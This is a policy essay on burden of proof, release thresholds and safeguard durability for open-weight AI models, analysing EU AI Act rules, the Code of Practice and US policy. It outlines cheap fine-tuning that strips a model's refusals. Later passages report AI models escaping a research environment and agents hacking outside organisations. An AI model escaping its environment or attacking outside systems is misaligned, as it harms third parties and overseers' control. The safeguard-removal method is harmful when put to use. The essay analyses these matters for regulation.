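*You Prove It! Why Should I?* (Solum, 1994) gives the legal terms for these questions: the burden of production, the risk of nonpersuasion and the standard of proof. In an ordinary injury lawsuit, the injured person has to bring evidence that the defendant caused the injury (the burden of production) and loses unless the jury is convinced (the risk of nonpersuasion) that this is more likely than not (the standard of proof). The injured person therefore loses if the jurors think the chances are exactly even, but if they are certain either way, it makes no difference who had to convince them.

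The party that has to produce the evidence need not be the one that loses out if the evidence is inconclusive. A government could require a developer to test its model and share the results, but allow the release unless they show danger. It could also test the model itself, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, and block the release unless the results show that the model is safe enough. Someone who says that developers should bear the burden of proof could mean either arrangement, but if the results were inconclusive, the first would allow the release and the second would block it.

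### Drugs and dietary supplements

US law has examples of both. *New drugs*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars the sale of a new drug without approval and requires the applicant to submit full reports of its safety investigations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may refuse approval if tests show the drug is unsafe. Under the eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, the federal rule on new drug applications, it may also refuse if the tests fail to show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The maker must therefore produce the evidence, and can be refused approval if that evidence is inconclusive.

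Congress did the reverse for vitamins, herbs and similar products in the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994*. Companies may keep selling ingredients that were on the US market before October 1994. To stop them, the government must prove in court that an ingredient presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury". The FDA told the U.S. Senate that it polices supplements mainly after they go on sale.

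Congress treated newer ingredients more strictly. Unless the ingredient was already present in food, the seller must send the FDA its evidence of safety at least 75 days before putting the product on the market. The government still bears the burden of proof in court, but it can win by showing that the available information is too limited to provide reasonable assurance of safety.

| Product | Who produces the evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive |
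|---|---|---|
| New drug | Maker | Maker |
| Supplement ingredient sold before October 1994 | Government | Government |
| Newer supplement ingredient | Maker, before sale | Mostly the maker |

Neither approach fits open weights very well. The FDA judges a drug for the uses on its label, but a release decision must also account for deliberate misuse. The supplement rules depend on regulators being able to withdraw a product after it has hurt people, which nobody can do with published weights.

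### A rule for release

The third question, how certain to be, has a fairly simple answer if policymakers can compare the two mistakes they might make. They might withhold a safe model or release an unsafe one. Let G be the benefit lost by withholding a safe model, L the net loss from releasing an unsafe one, and p the chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model then has an expected value of

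(1 − p)G − pL

and withholding it has a value of zero. Release is better when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which rearranges to

p < G/(G + L)

Suppose releasing a safe model would bring the public $1 billion in benefits (G) and releasing an unsafe one would do $99 billion in net damage (L). The expected benefit exceeds the expected loss only if the probability that the model is unsafe (p) is below 1%. At exactly 1%, both are $0.99 billion.

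| Loss compared with benefit | Release only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

The first row matches the "more likely than not" standard of civil lawsuits, which makes sense when releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one would be about equally bad. A policymaker who uses this standard for a model that might help someone start an epidemic is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that mistakenly releasing it would do no more harm than withholding a safe model.

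Doctors have a rule of the same form. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain that a doctor who can't do any more tests should treat a patient once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who is not. Withholding a model corresponds to treatment, so L replaces B and G replaces H.

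They also warn against counting the same thing in both the probability and the outcome, which is easy to do with AI models. If "unsafe" means that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, L has to account for the chance that nobody uses it that way. But "unsafe" might instead mean that someone will use the model in an attack, in which case p already includes that chance and L is the full damage. If one adviser supplies p in the second sense and another supplies L in the first, the policymaker will discount for the same chance twice and underestimate the risk.

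G and L should both cover only what the release adds. Developers are right that L is smaller when a comparable model is already public, but G is smaller too, because people who want the benefits can use that model instead. The threshold rises only if L falls by a larger proportion than G.

### When withholding only delays the benefit

The rule so far treats withholding as permanent, but only publication is irreversible. A developer that holds back weights today can publish them next year, so the choice is often between releasing now and testing for longer.

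Let D be the benefit lost during the delay. If the extra tests would reveal for certain whether the model is safe, waiting costs D when the model is safe and saves L when it isn't. Releasing now is better only when

p < D/(D + L)

Suppose people would use the model for two years and benefit evenly throughout. The loss from a three-month delay, D, is then an eighth of G. If L is still 99 times G, it is 792 times D, and p must be below about 0.13% instead of 1%. The standard is about eight times as strict because only the delay can be reversed.

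If the extra tests would catch only a share q of unsafe models, the condition becomes p < D/(D + qL). When q is zero, waiting loses some of the benefit without catching any unsafe models, so a model that already meets the original rule should be released immediately. A regulator who asks for another three months should therefore be able to say what the tests might find, and should be able to do so again for each further extension, since eight such delays would use up the whole benefit.

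*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of irreversible technologies, also distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. Learning by doing is risky because society can't undo what it has done, while learning by waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. A hosted service allows much learning by doing at lower risk, since the company can withdraw the model. It also gives many users part of the benefit during the wait, which makes D smaller. This is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and tests at each stage before publishing the weights.

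It also matters whether a delay ends on a set date or once a result is reached. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for pacing AI and notes that each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 fixed the date, so any problem that took longer than two weeks to solve would remain in the published model. If Z.ai had promised to wait until the safeguards passed a stated test, the release date would have been uncertain instead.

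### How evidence of durability lowers the chance

A safeguard can change the decision by lowering p, and tests of its durability show by how much. The size of the change depends on how often unsafe models would pass the same test:

new odds = old odds × (share of unsafe models that pass ÷ share of safe models that pass)

Suppose a policymaker starts with a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 19, and requires that chance to be no more than 1% for release. The developer reports that the model's safeguard withstood tampering. If the test was demanding, perhaps 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones would pass it. The odds that the model is unsafe then fall to 1 to 171, or about 0.6%, which meets the standard. If the attack budget was so small that 60% of unsafe models would also pass, the chance falls to about 3.4%, which does not meet the standard.

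The developer could describe both results in the same words, so a policymaker who doesn't know the attack budget can't tell how far to lower p.

Passing the demanding test doesn't quite settle whether to release the model, because the remaining 0.6% chance that it is unsafe is still above the 0.13% threshold that applied when three more months would reveal the truth. With the same figures for G, L and D, waiting would be worthwhile if the extra tests could catch more than about a fifth of the unsafe models that had passed so far.

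These percentages are invented. Nobody knows how many unsafe models would pass today's tests, partly because test designers have few confirmed unsafe models to try them on.

### The case for making regulators prove harm

The best-known recent plea for openness is the industry letter of 24 July 2026. According to PPC Land, it came four days after Axios reported that US officials had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and it started with 77 signatories. Microsoft reported more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that premature restrictions would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. In practice, the government would have to produce evidence of harm and could not impose restrictions if that evidence was inconclusive. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase chip sales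 for companies like Nvidia, which signed the letter.

Their case is stronger than their interest in it might suggest. A cautious official can underestimate G without ever finding out, because people see the harm from a dangerous release but not what a clinic or start-up would have built on a blocked model. Withholding weights also carries risks, which the simple rule sets at zero. The signatories point out that attackers can breach closed models, closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

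AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) puts the standard more precisely. Governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only for an "unacceptable risk that cannot be mitigated through less costly means". Developers' safeguards are only one defence among many, since banks, for example, can block suspicious payments. By August 2025, developers had already shared more than 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which gives some idea of what a restriction would put at stake. The essay also compares AI with speech, groceries and electricity, which nobody would let a government restrict without specific evidence of harm. (In the United States, free-speech law may itself limit any rule that requires permission to publish.)

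The essay's factual premise was that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages", but within a year Kimi K3 had completed its simulated attack on a company network. That weakens the case for treating every model as safe by default, though it doesn't affect the argument about hidden benefits.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions on open models may move risk rather than reduce it. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so for much of the world open weights are one of the few ways to use AI without depending on a foreign provider. If governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal copies, smuggled chips and providers with less oversight. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million of export-controlled Nvidia chips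 between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

Both examples show that people evade bans, but not that evasion leaves society worse off than open release would. Nobody can monitor what people do with private copies of published weights either. Gomes's own remedy would end open release, as people now understand it, for the most capable models. He proposes security features in AI chips that would record large training runs and tie those models to approved hardware, so that nobody could copy them without permission.

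### The case for making developers show safety

The opposite view draws on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before the science is settled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, concludes that the threat AI may pose to human survival could in theory call for precautionary regulation because scientists still disagree about it. It criticizes opponents of regulation for treating the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. The paper concerns AI in general, but the argument is strongest for published weights because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

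Developers are also in the best position to produce the evidence. They have the model months before anyone else, along with the training data and the computing power to attack it. If regulators have to prove that a model is dangerous, developers have a reason not to run worst-case tests, since the results can only help the regulator's case. Putting the burden of proof on developers gives them a reason to run those tests, and to do so well enough to convince a sceptic.

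Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position between the two camps in a post Anthropic published on 27 July, three days after the industry letter. He argued that banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop the people who would misuse them, since those people are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He instead wants mandatory tests of both open and closed models for risks from hacking, biology and the model's own behaviour. These tests, rather than assumptions, should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether safeguards can help.

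This specifies who must produce evidence but not who loses if the evidence is unclear. The AI Frontiers essay also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision. Amodei's proposal is close to that essay's if a doubtful result allows release, and close to drug approval if a doubtful result blocks it. Much of the public dispute about openness is about this choice, which neither the letter nor the reply addresses directly.

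### Whether anyone can prove a model safe

Defenders of openness object that a duty to prove safety is impossible to meet, since tests set only a lower bound on the danger. If testers try 299 attacks chosen at random and all fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed, but real attackers don't choose at random.

The rule requires only that p be low enough, so the objection, which defeats a demand for certainty, doesn't apply to it. Drug regulators also ask for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" rather than certainty, and they apply separate considerations to drugs for life-threatening illnesses, presumably because those patients lose more by waiting. A developer can likewise use tests to support a limited claim, such as that a group with $1 million and no specialist data could not bring the model up to a stated level of ability.

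But the objection is a serious one for the most capable models. If L is very large and today's tests miss many unsafe models, developers may have no honest way to get p below the threshold. A duty to prove safety would then have the effect of a ban. That may be the right policy for some models, but legislators who adopt it should say that they are banning those models, so that the public can debate the ban.

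When someone destroys evidence, a court can presume that it would have hurt their case. In Solum's example, a man burns his late mother's will, and the court infers that the will was unfavourable to him. A court could presume the same about files that a company shredded routinely, if destroying them was unreasonable. A policymaker could likewise presume that a missing test result would have hurt a developer's case if the developer could have run a standard tampering test and didn't, or ran one and withheld the result. The presumption would be unfair to a developer that couldn't afford the test.

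### The cost to smaller developers

Many critics suspect that testing rules would protect the large companies that can most easily comply with them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks expects long waits for approval and a handicap in competition with China. Amodei answers that Anthropic's proposals often exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he concedes that big chains probably find it easier to comply.

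The restaurant comparison doesn't fully answer the worry about open weights. AI Frontiers points out that exemptions for cheap models end abruptly near the frontier, where an open developer faces duties designed around closed companies. An open developer also earns less from each model, because anyone else can host it. A worst-case test with a seven-figure computing budget adds perhaps 1% to the costs of a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but for a small team that has fine-tuned somebody else's model, it might cost more than all the team's other work.

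Exempting small companies would be a poor solution, since an attacker doesn't care about the developer's revenue. It would be better to exempt models that are clearly too weak to matter and have public institutes test the rest, at least for developers that can't pay. A government can pay for the evidence and still block the release if the evidence is inconclusive. A deadline for the regulator, like the 75-day notice period for new supplement ingredients, would shorten the queues. But if the regulator's silence counted as permission, an understaffed agency could let through a release that nobody can reverse, so the agency should also have enough staff to meet the deadline.

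### When nobody can estimate the loss

Applying the rule requires a figure for L, and no one has a reliable one. Solum distinguishes risk, where people can at least estimate the probabilities, from ignorance, where they can't. Under ignorance, a person can guess, choose the option with the least bad worst case, or choose the one with the best possible outcome. Solum finds serious problems with each strategy and no general argument that any is the most rational. Precaution resembles the second strategy and openness by default the third, which may be why more argument so rarely settles the dispute.

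Policymakers usually have at least a rough idea of how L compares with G, though. Suppose they believe only that L is between 10 and 1,000 times G. The threshold is then between about 0.1% and 9%. A model with a 20% chance of being unsafe fails anywhere in that range and one with a 0.05% chance passes, so policymakers can decide both cases without knowing the exact threshold. They can also start with p and work out how large L can be. If p is about 2%, release is right only if L is less than 49 times G, and most people could say whether that seems plausible for a model that is good at virology.

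In the middle of the range, the worst possibilities matter most. If there is a 90% chance that L is 10 times G and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times G, L averages 109 times G and the threshold is about 0.9%. The less likely case, 1,000 times G, accounts for more than nine-tenths of that average.

AI Frontiers objects to this kind of reasoning and argues that risk estimates should count for less when confidence in them is low, since otherwise anyone could block any technology by imagining a large enough disaster. That rule is a fair protection against pure speculation, but low confidence also means that the danger could be greater than the estimate, so discounting the estimate automatically favours release. It would be better to require some concrete sign of danger, such as a worst-case test result near the danger level, before a speculative L can count against a model. Estimates of G deserve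 the same scrutiny, because claims about future prosperity are speculative too.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

A government that waits for proof of harm is choosing to allow releases in the meantime. The first injuries from a dietary supplement can prompt a recall that protects later customers, but published weights cannot be recalled, so evidence of harm from one release can only inform decisions about the next.

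Defenders of openness can reply that holding back is also a choice, and that past warnings have often proved premature. *Technology Speed Limits* says that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This is good evidence against the pause but weaker evidence for releasing weights, because the companies running the leading systems could have withdrawn them if something had gone wrong.

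A short clean record is also weak evidence of how likely rare disasters are. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be about a 73% chance of going three years without one. The record has changed since the paper appeared in June 2026. In July, OpenAI's own models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks.

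Waiting for more evidence is useful only if someone can act on it. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 28 July, Amodei and more than 1,300 other employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. For open weights, the equivalent would be tests that regulators trust and the legal power to delay a release while those tests run.

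### A burden that rises with capability

A single burden of proof for all models is hard to defend. Proving that a weak model is safe wastes money, and waiting for proof that a very capable one is harmful may be disastrous. Congress faced a similar problem with dietary supplements and required more evidence of safety for new ingredients than for familiar ones. For AI models, the duty to prove safety could increase with the model's capabilities.

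| What tests show | What the developer must supply | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly weaker than models already public | Basic test results | Release goes ahead |
| Level with the best public models or better, but below the danger level in worst-case tests | Worst-case results checked by outsiders, with budgets for any safeguard it relies on | Release waits while further tests could realistically settle the matter |
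| Above the danger level in worst-case tests | Proof that the release adds little risk or that its benefits outweigh the risk | Weights stay private |

The government would bear the burden of proof in the first row and the developer in the third. In the second row, the developer would produce the evidence, and the rule for delays would determine how long testing continues. Built-in safeguards matter most in the second row, because a durable one can keep a capable model below the danger level. They can't help much in the third row, where testers have already tried to remove them and found the model dangerous.

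Some economic research supports adjustable limits. *Technology Speed Limits* studies a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns about the dangers of its own technology. The regulator does best by capping how far the company may go and raising the cap as evidence of safety comes in. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) starts from a similar problem, in which people learn whether a technology is beneficial or harmful only by developing it. Both papers are about developing technology in general, and neither models rival countries that ignore the cap. They fit open weights in one respect, because a regulator can't undo a release but can still stop the next one.

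A sliding burden of proof gives developers a reason to make their models look weak. A company could test carelessly, or test before the last round of training, to be placed in a row with a lighter burden. Outside testers should therefore choose the row by testing the version the developer intends to publish. The first row also has the rising-baseline problem, so the danger level should stay fixed until defences improve enough to justify raising it.

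## How EU law treats safeguards on open weights

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's duties already increase with the capability of its model. The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, apply to any "provider" that places such a model on the EU market, including by putting the weights online. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively.

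### What the open-source exemption covers

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights and information about its architecture and use are public. Foreign providers of such models also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU.

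Many open-weight models don't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, because the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. It may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate.

The AI Act's open-source exemption covers paperwork because publishing a model already makes much of it transparent, and because legislators wanted to encourage research and innovation. Neither reason concerns the model's safety, since people can misuse a model just as easily when others can inspect it. The exemption therefore ends when a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

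### When a model poses systemic risk

A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

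The European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason to leave a model out of the class, so a developer can't avoid the duties by pointing to refusal training. Training-data filtering is less clear, because providers may describe how they selected their data when they argue that a model lacks advanced capabilities. But a leading model that lacked only virology knowledge would probably still count as one of the most advanced.

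The compute threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours of training for the larger gpt-oss model. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training used 40% of that, the total is

2.1 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or less than a third of the threshold. This is a rough estimate, and some computing that counts towards the threshold may be missing from OpenAI's figure. A developer that trains a small model to imitate a larger one also doesn't have to count the computing that went into the larger one. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but then it has to make the case itself.

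A model can also leave the class as others improve, because the Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability. The developer of an open-weight model that trails the best closed models by six months could argue that it is no longer among the most advanced, even if it is more dangerous than anything the public could download before. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted the class to stay small. They assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the compute threshold. A small class would keep the AI Office's workload manageable, but for open weights it has the same weakness as using closed models as a baseline.

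### Article 55 and the voluntary Code

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other security breaches. Article 55 doesn't require them to get the AI Office's approval before publishing the weights.

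These duties are broad, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 with specific ways to meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A year later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* confirmed that such codes create no legal presumption of compliance. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by formally approving it.

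OpenAI and the French company Mistral, which both publish some model weights, said in July 2025 that they would sign the Code. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported. A provider that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information.

### What the Code requires before release

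The Code's Safety and Security chapter (reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. For each, the developer defines measurable capability levels and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.

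The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understated what the model can do or people get around the model's safeguards. The Code doesn't specify the size of this margin, so the developer chooses it as well as the danger level.

The most important provision for open weights is Measure 5.1 of the Code, which requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning or jailbreaks. How robust they must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A filter that is adequate for a hosted service would therefore not be enough for published weights. The Code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of risk, so a signatory that publishes weights has to consider tampering even if its hosted service has a good safety record.

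The more a developer's case depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including by fine-tuning. The developer must also consider whether the safeguard will become less effective. The Code sets no attack budget for these tests, but testers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out the model's capabilities and be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. A test with a hobbyist's resources is not enough if the developer is worried about a well-funded criminal group.

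Testers also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and normally requires independent outside evaluators. The developer must report the risk with safeguards in place and compare it with results that show the model's full capabilities. Together these rules come close to the worst-case test described earlier. Their main weakness is that the developer chooses which misuse scenarios to consider, and can make the test easier by assuming a weak adversary.

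The Code lists staged access as an example of a mitigation. A developer can give vetted users access first, widen access as it learns more, and not offer the weights for download "initially". Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 would fit that description, because the Code does not require a minimum wait or a particular test result before the next stage.

The reporting deadline also suits hosted models better. Signatories must give the AI Office a full report by the time they release a model, but the Office can let them send it up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim report with their reasons for going ahead. The Office could still ask for changes to a hosted model after reading the test results, but by then people might have been downloading an open-weight model for three weeks.

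### Comparison with a model already judged safe

A signatory can do less work, for example by skipping the independent evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different way for harm to happen. Its safeguards must not be weaker in a way that materially increases the risk.

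A developer therefore probably can't use its own hosted model as the reference when publishing the same model's weights, because the published version would lack the filters and monitoring even though its test scores would be identical.

A developer would also struggle to use a rival's open-weight model as its reference model. It must have all the information it would need to fully assess the reference model's risks, and the weights alone may not provide that. The reference model's own risk must also seem acceptable. That second requirement is stricter than the usual argument from marginal risk, under which a dangerous model that is already public can help justify releasing another.

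The rule has a gap, though, because a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

Under the Code's security rules, a signatory doesn't have to protect a model's weights against theft if a more capable model is already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The duty also ends once a developer publishes a model's weights.

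### Who has to prove what

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to add safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The table lists these powers alongside the earlier steps. The last column is partly interpretation because the Act does not spell out every result.

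| Step | Who supplies the evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Provider contests the class for a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider | The extra duties apply |
| Commission designates a model below that threshold | Commission | The extra duties don't apply |
| Signatory decides whether to release | Developer | It should hold the model back, but it makes that judgement itself |
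| Commission seeks more safeguards or a recall | Commission | The model stays available |

Before release, the developer bears the burden of proof and also judges whether it has met it. The Commission has to justify having a model changed or withdrawn. This can work for a hosted service, because the Commission can still get a dangerous model withdrawn after release. The developer's decision matters far more for open weights, because withdrawing a model doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

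### Someone who strips a model's safeguards

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens and counts as a systemic risk. Someone downloads the model, removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on 51 harmful examples, and uploads the result. Does this person now have a provider's duties?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. For a given model, computing is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so the threshold for a model trained on about 15 trillion tokens is about 5 trillion. Training on 51 examples of 500 tokens each, ten times over, uses 255,000 tokens, or about one twenty-millionth of the threshold.

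Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out takes more training, but still far less than the one-third threshold. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on models originally trained on 550 billion, and could have used 600 times as many without reaching a third of the original training.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training used, the line for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. By the rough estimate above, that is slightly more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss from scratch.

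A hobbyist who removes the refusals from an open-weight model almost certainly has no duties as a provider under the EU AI Act. The European Commission says it will base enforcement on its guidelines, and its *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning won't make anyone a provider. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist. There is a legal argument for the opposite conclusion, because the guidelines' one-third rule is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could greatly increase its systemic risk at almost no cost. Other laws may also apply to what people do with the modified model.

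Under the Commission's reasoning, much of the responsibility falls on the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications would change the risk. This implies that developers can foresee the effects of smaller ones, and they can very easily foresee that someone will cheaply remove a model's refusals. The developer is also the right party to address this risk, because it can test for tampering before release, whereas a duty on every modifier would burden thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes. But if the original model is not in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 doesn't require anyone to address the risk that someone will strip its safeguards.

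A newer EU rule is based on a system's purpose rather than on computing power. The July 2026 regulation bans marketing AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans using any AI system to make such material, including by getting around its safeguards. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

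The same regulation is more lenient than the Code towards developers whose systems have other purposes. Their safeguards must withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", so a developer may not be responsible for circumvention by someone who retrains the model. It is unclear whether fine-tuning on a few dozen examples would count as a significant modification.

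### What a recall can achieve

If the Commission asked a developer to recall an open-weight model, the developer could remove the weights from its own pages, stop hosting the model and tell businesses to stop using it. Law-abiding companies would probably comply, but people who wanted the model for its dangerous abilities would keep their copies.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. Someone who fine-tunes the model slightly and uploads it under another name is usually not a provider, so the Commission can't use this power to make them take it down. A recall is still useful if few people have downloaded the model, or if it is so large that most people depend on hosting companies to run it.

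The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is 30% of turnover for a company that takes in €50 million. The threat of a fine may make developers more careful before release, when care does the most good. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. This is probably its most useful power over open weights, because at that stage the Commission can still prevent the first download.

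### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright, but dates the requests to 1 September.

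The Commission has also threatened to go further. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own), which had broken into another company's systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

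Those cases concern what happened while the companies still controlled their models. There seems to be no public report so far of the Commission restricting or recalling an open-weight model, or issuing a fine over one. The most important legal questions about open weights, such as how durable a safeguard must be to count as "sufficiently robust", therefore remain untested.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to settle them quickly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit evaluating models had 36 people in July. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission should give the Office adequate resources, but the amount is left to the EU's budget process. The Office can get some help from outsiders through the channels it has opened for public complaints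 and whistleblowers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cutoff, so it does not get this extra time. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model does, because it came out in 2024. By the deadline, people will have been able to download its weights for about three years.

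## How US policy treats safeguards on open weights

No federal law requires developers to show that a model's safeguards withstand tampering before publishing its weights. Federal agencies have studied the question since 2023, but Congress has not passed any of the three serious proposals for regulating leading models. A few states have binding rules, mostly about disclosure.

### The decision to wait for evidence

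In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study powerful models whose weights are widely available. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. As in the EU, refusal training could not exempt a model, because the definition included models with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing their dangerous abilities.

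NTIA took public comments in early 2024 and published its report that July. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* describes three options. The government could restrict the publication of weights, keep evaluating open models while building the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA recommended the second. It advised against restricting weights "at this time" but wanted the government to keep that option for certain classes of model.

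Part of the case for restricting open weights was that people can fine-tune away a model's safeguards and the developer can't stop them. NTIA accepted this but weighed it against the benefits of open weights for competition and research. It also considered how much risk open weights add beyond that posed by closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

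Publication stayed legal because the evidence was inconclusive and the burden of proof was on the government. Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the evaluation showed a need. The government therefore had to find the evidence, and publication would stay legal if that evidence was unclear. If the burden had been on developers, an official reading the same evidence would have had to recommend restricting publication.

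That was a reasonable choice in 2024, when open-weight models were much weaker. But waiting for evidence gets riskier as models improve. The government can reduce that risk by testing closed models, because open-weight models tend to gain the same abilities within months. CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 and the GLM models are roughly the monitoring that NTIA recommended. But the government still has no law written to let it act on the results. If tests found an American model dangerous, officials who wanted to stop its publication would have to rely on persuasion or stretch powers meant for other purposes.

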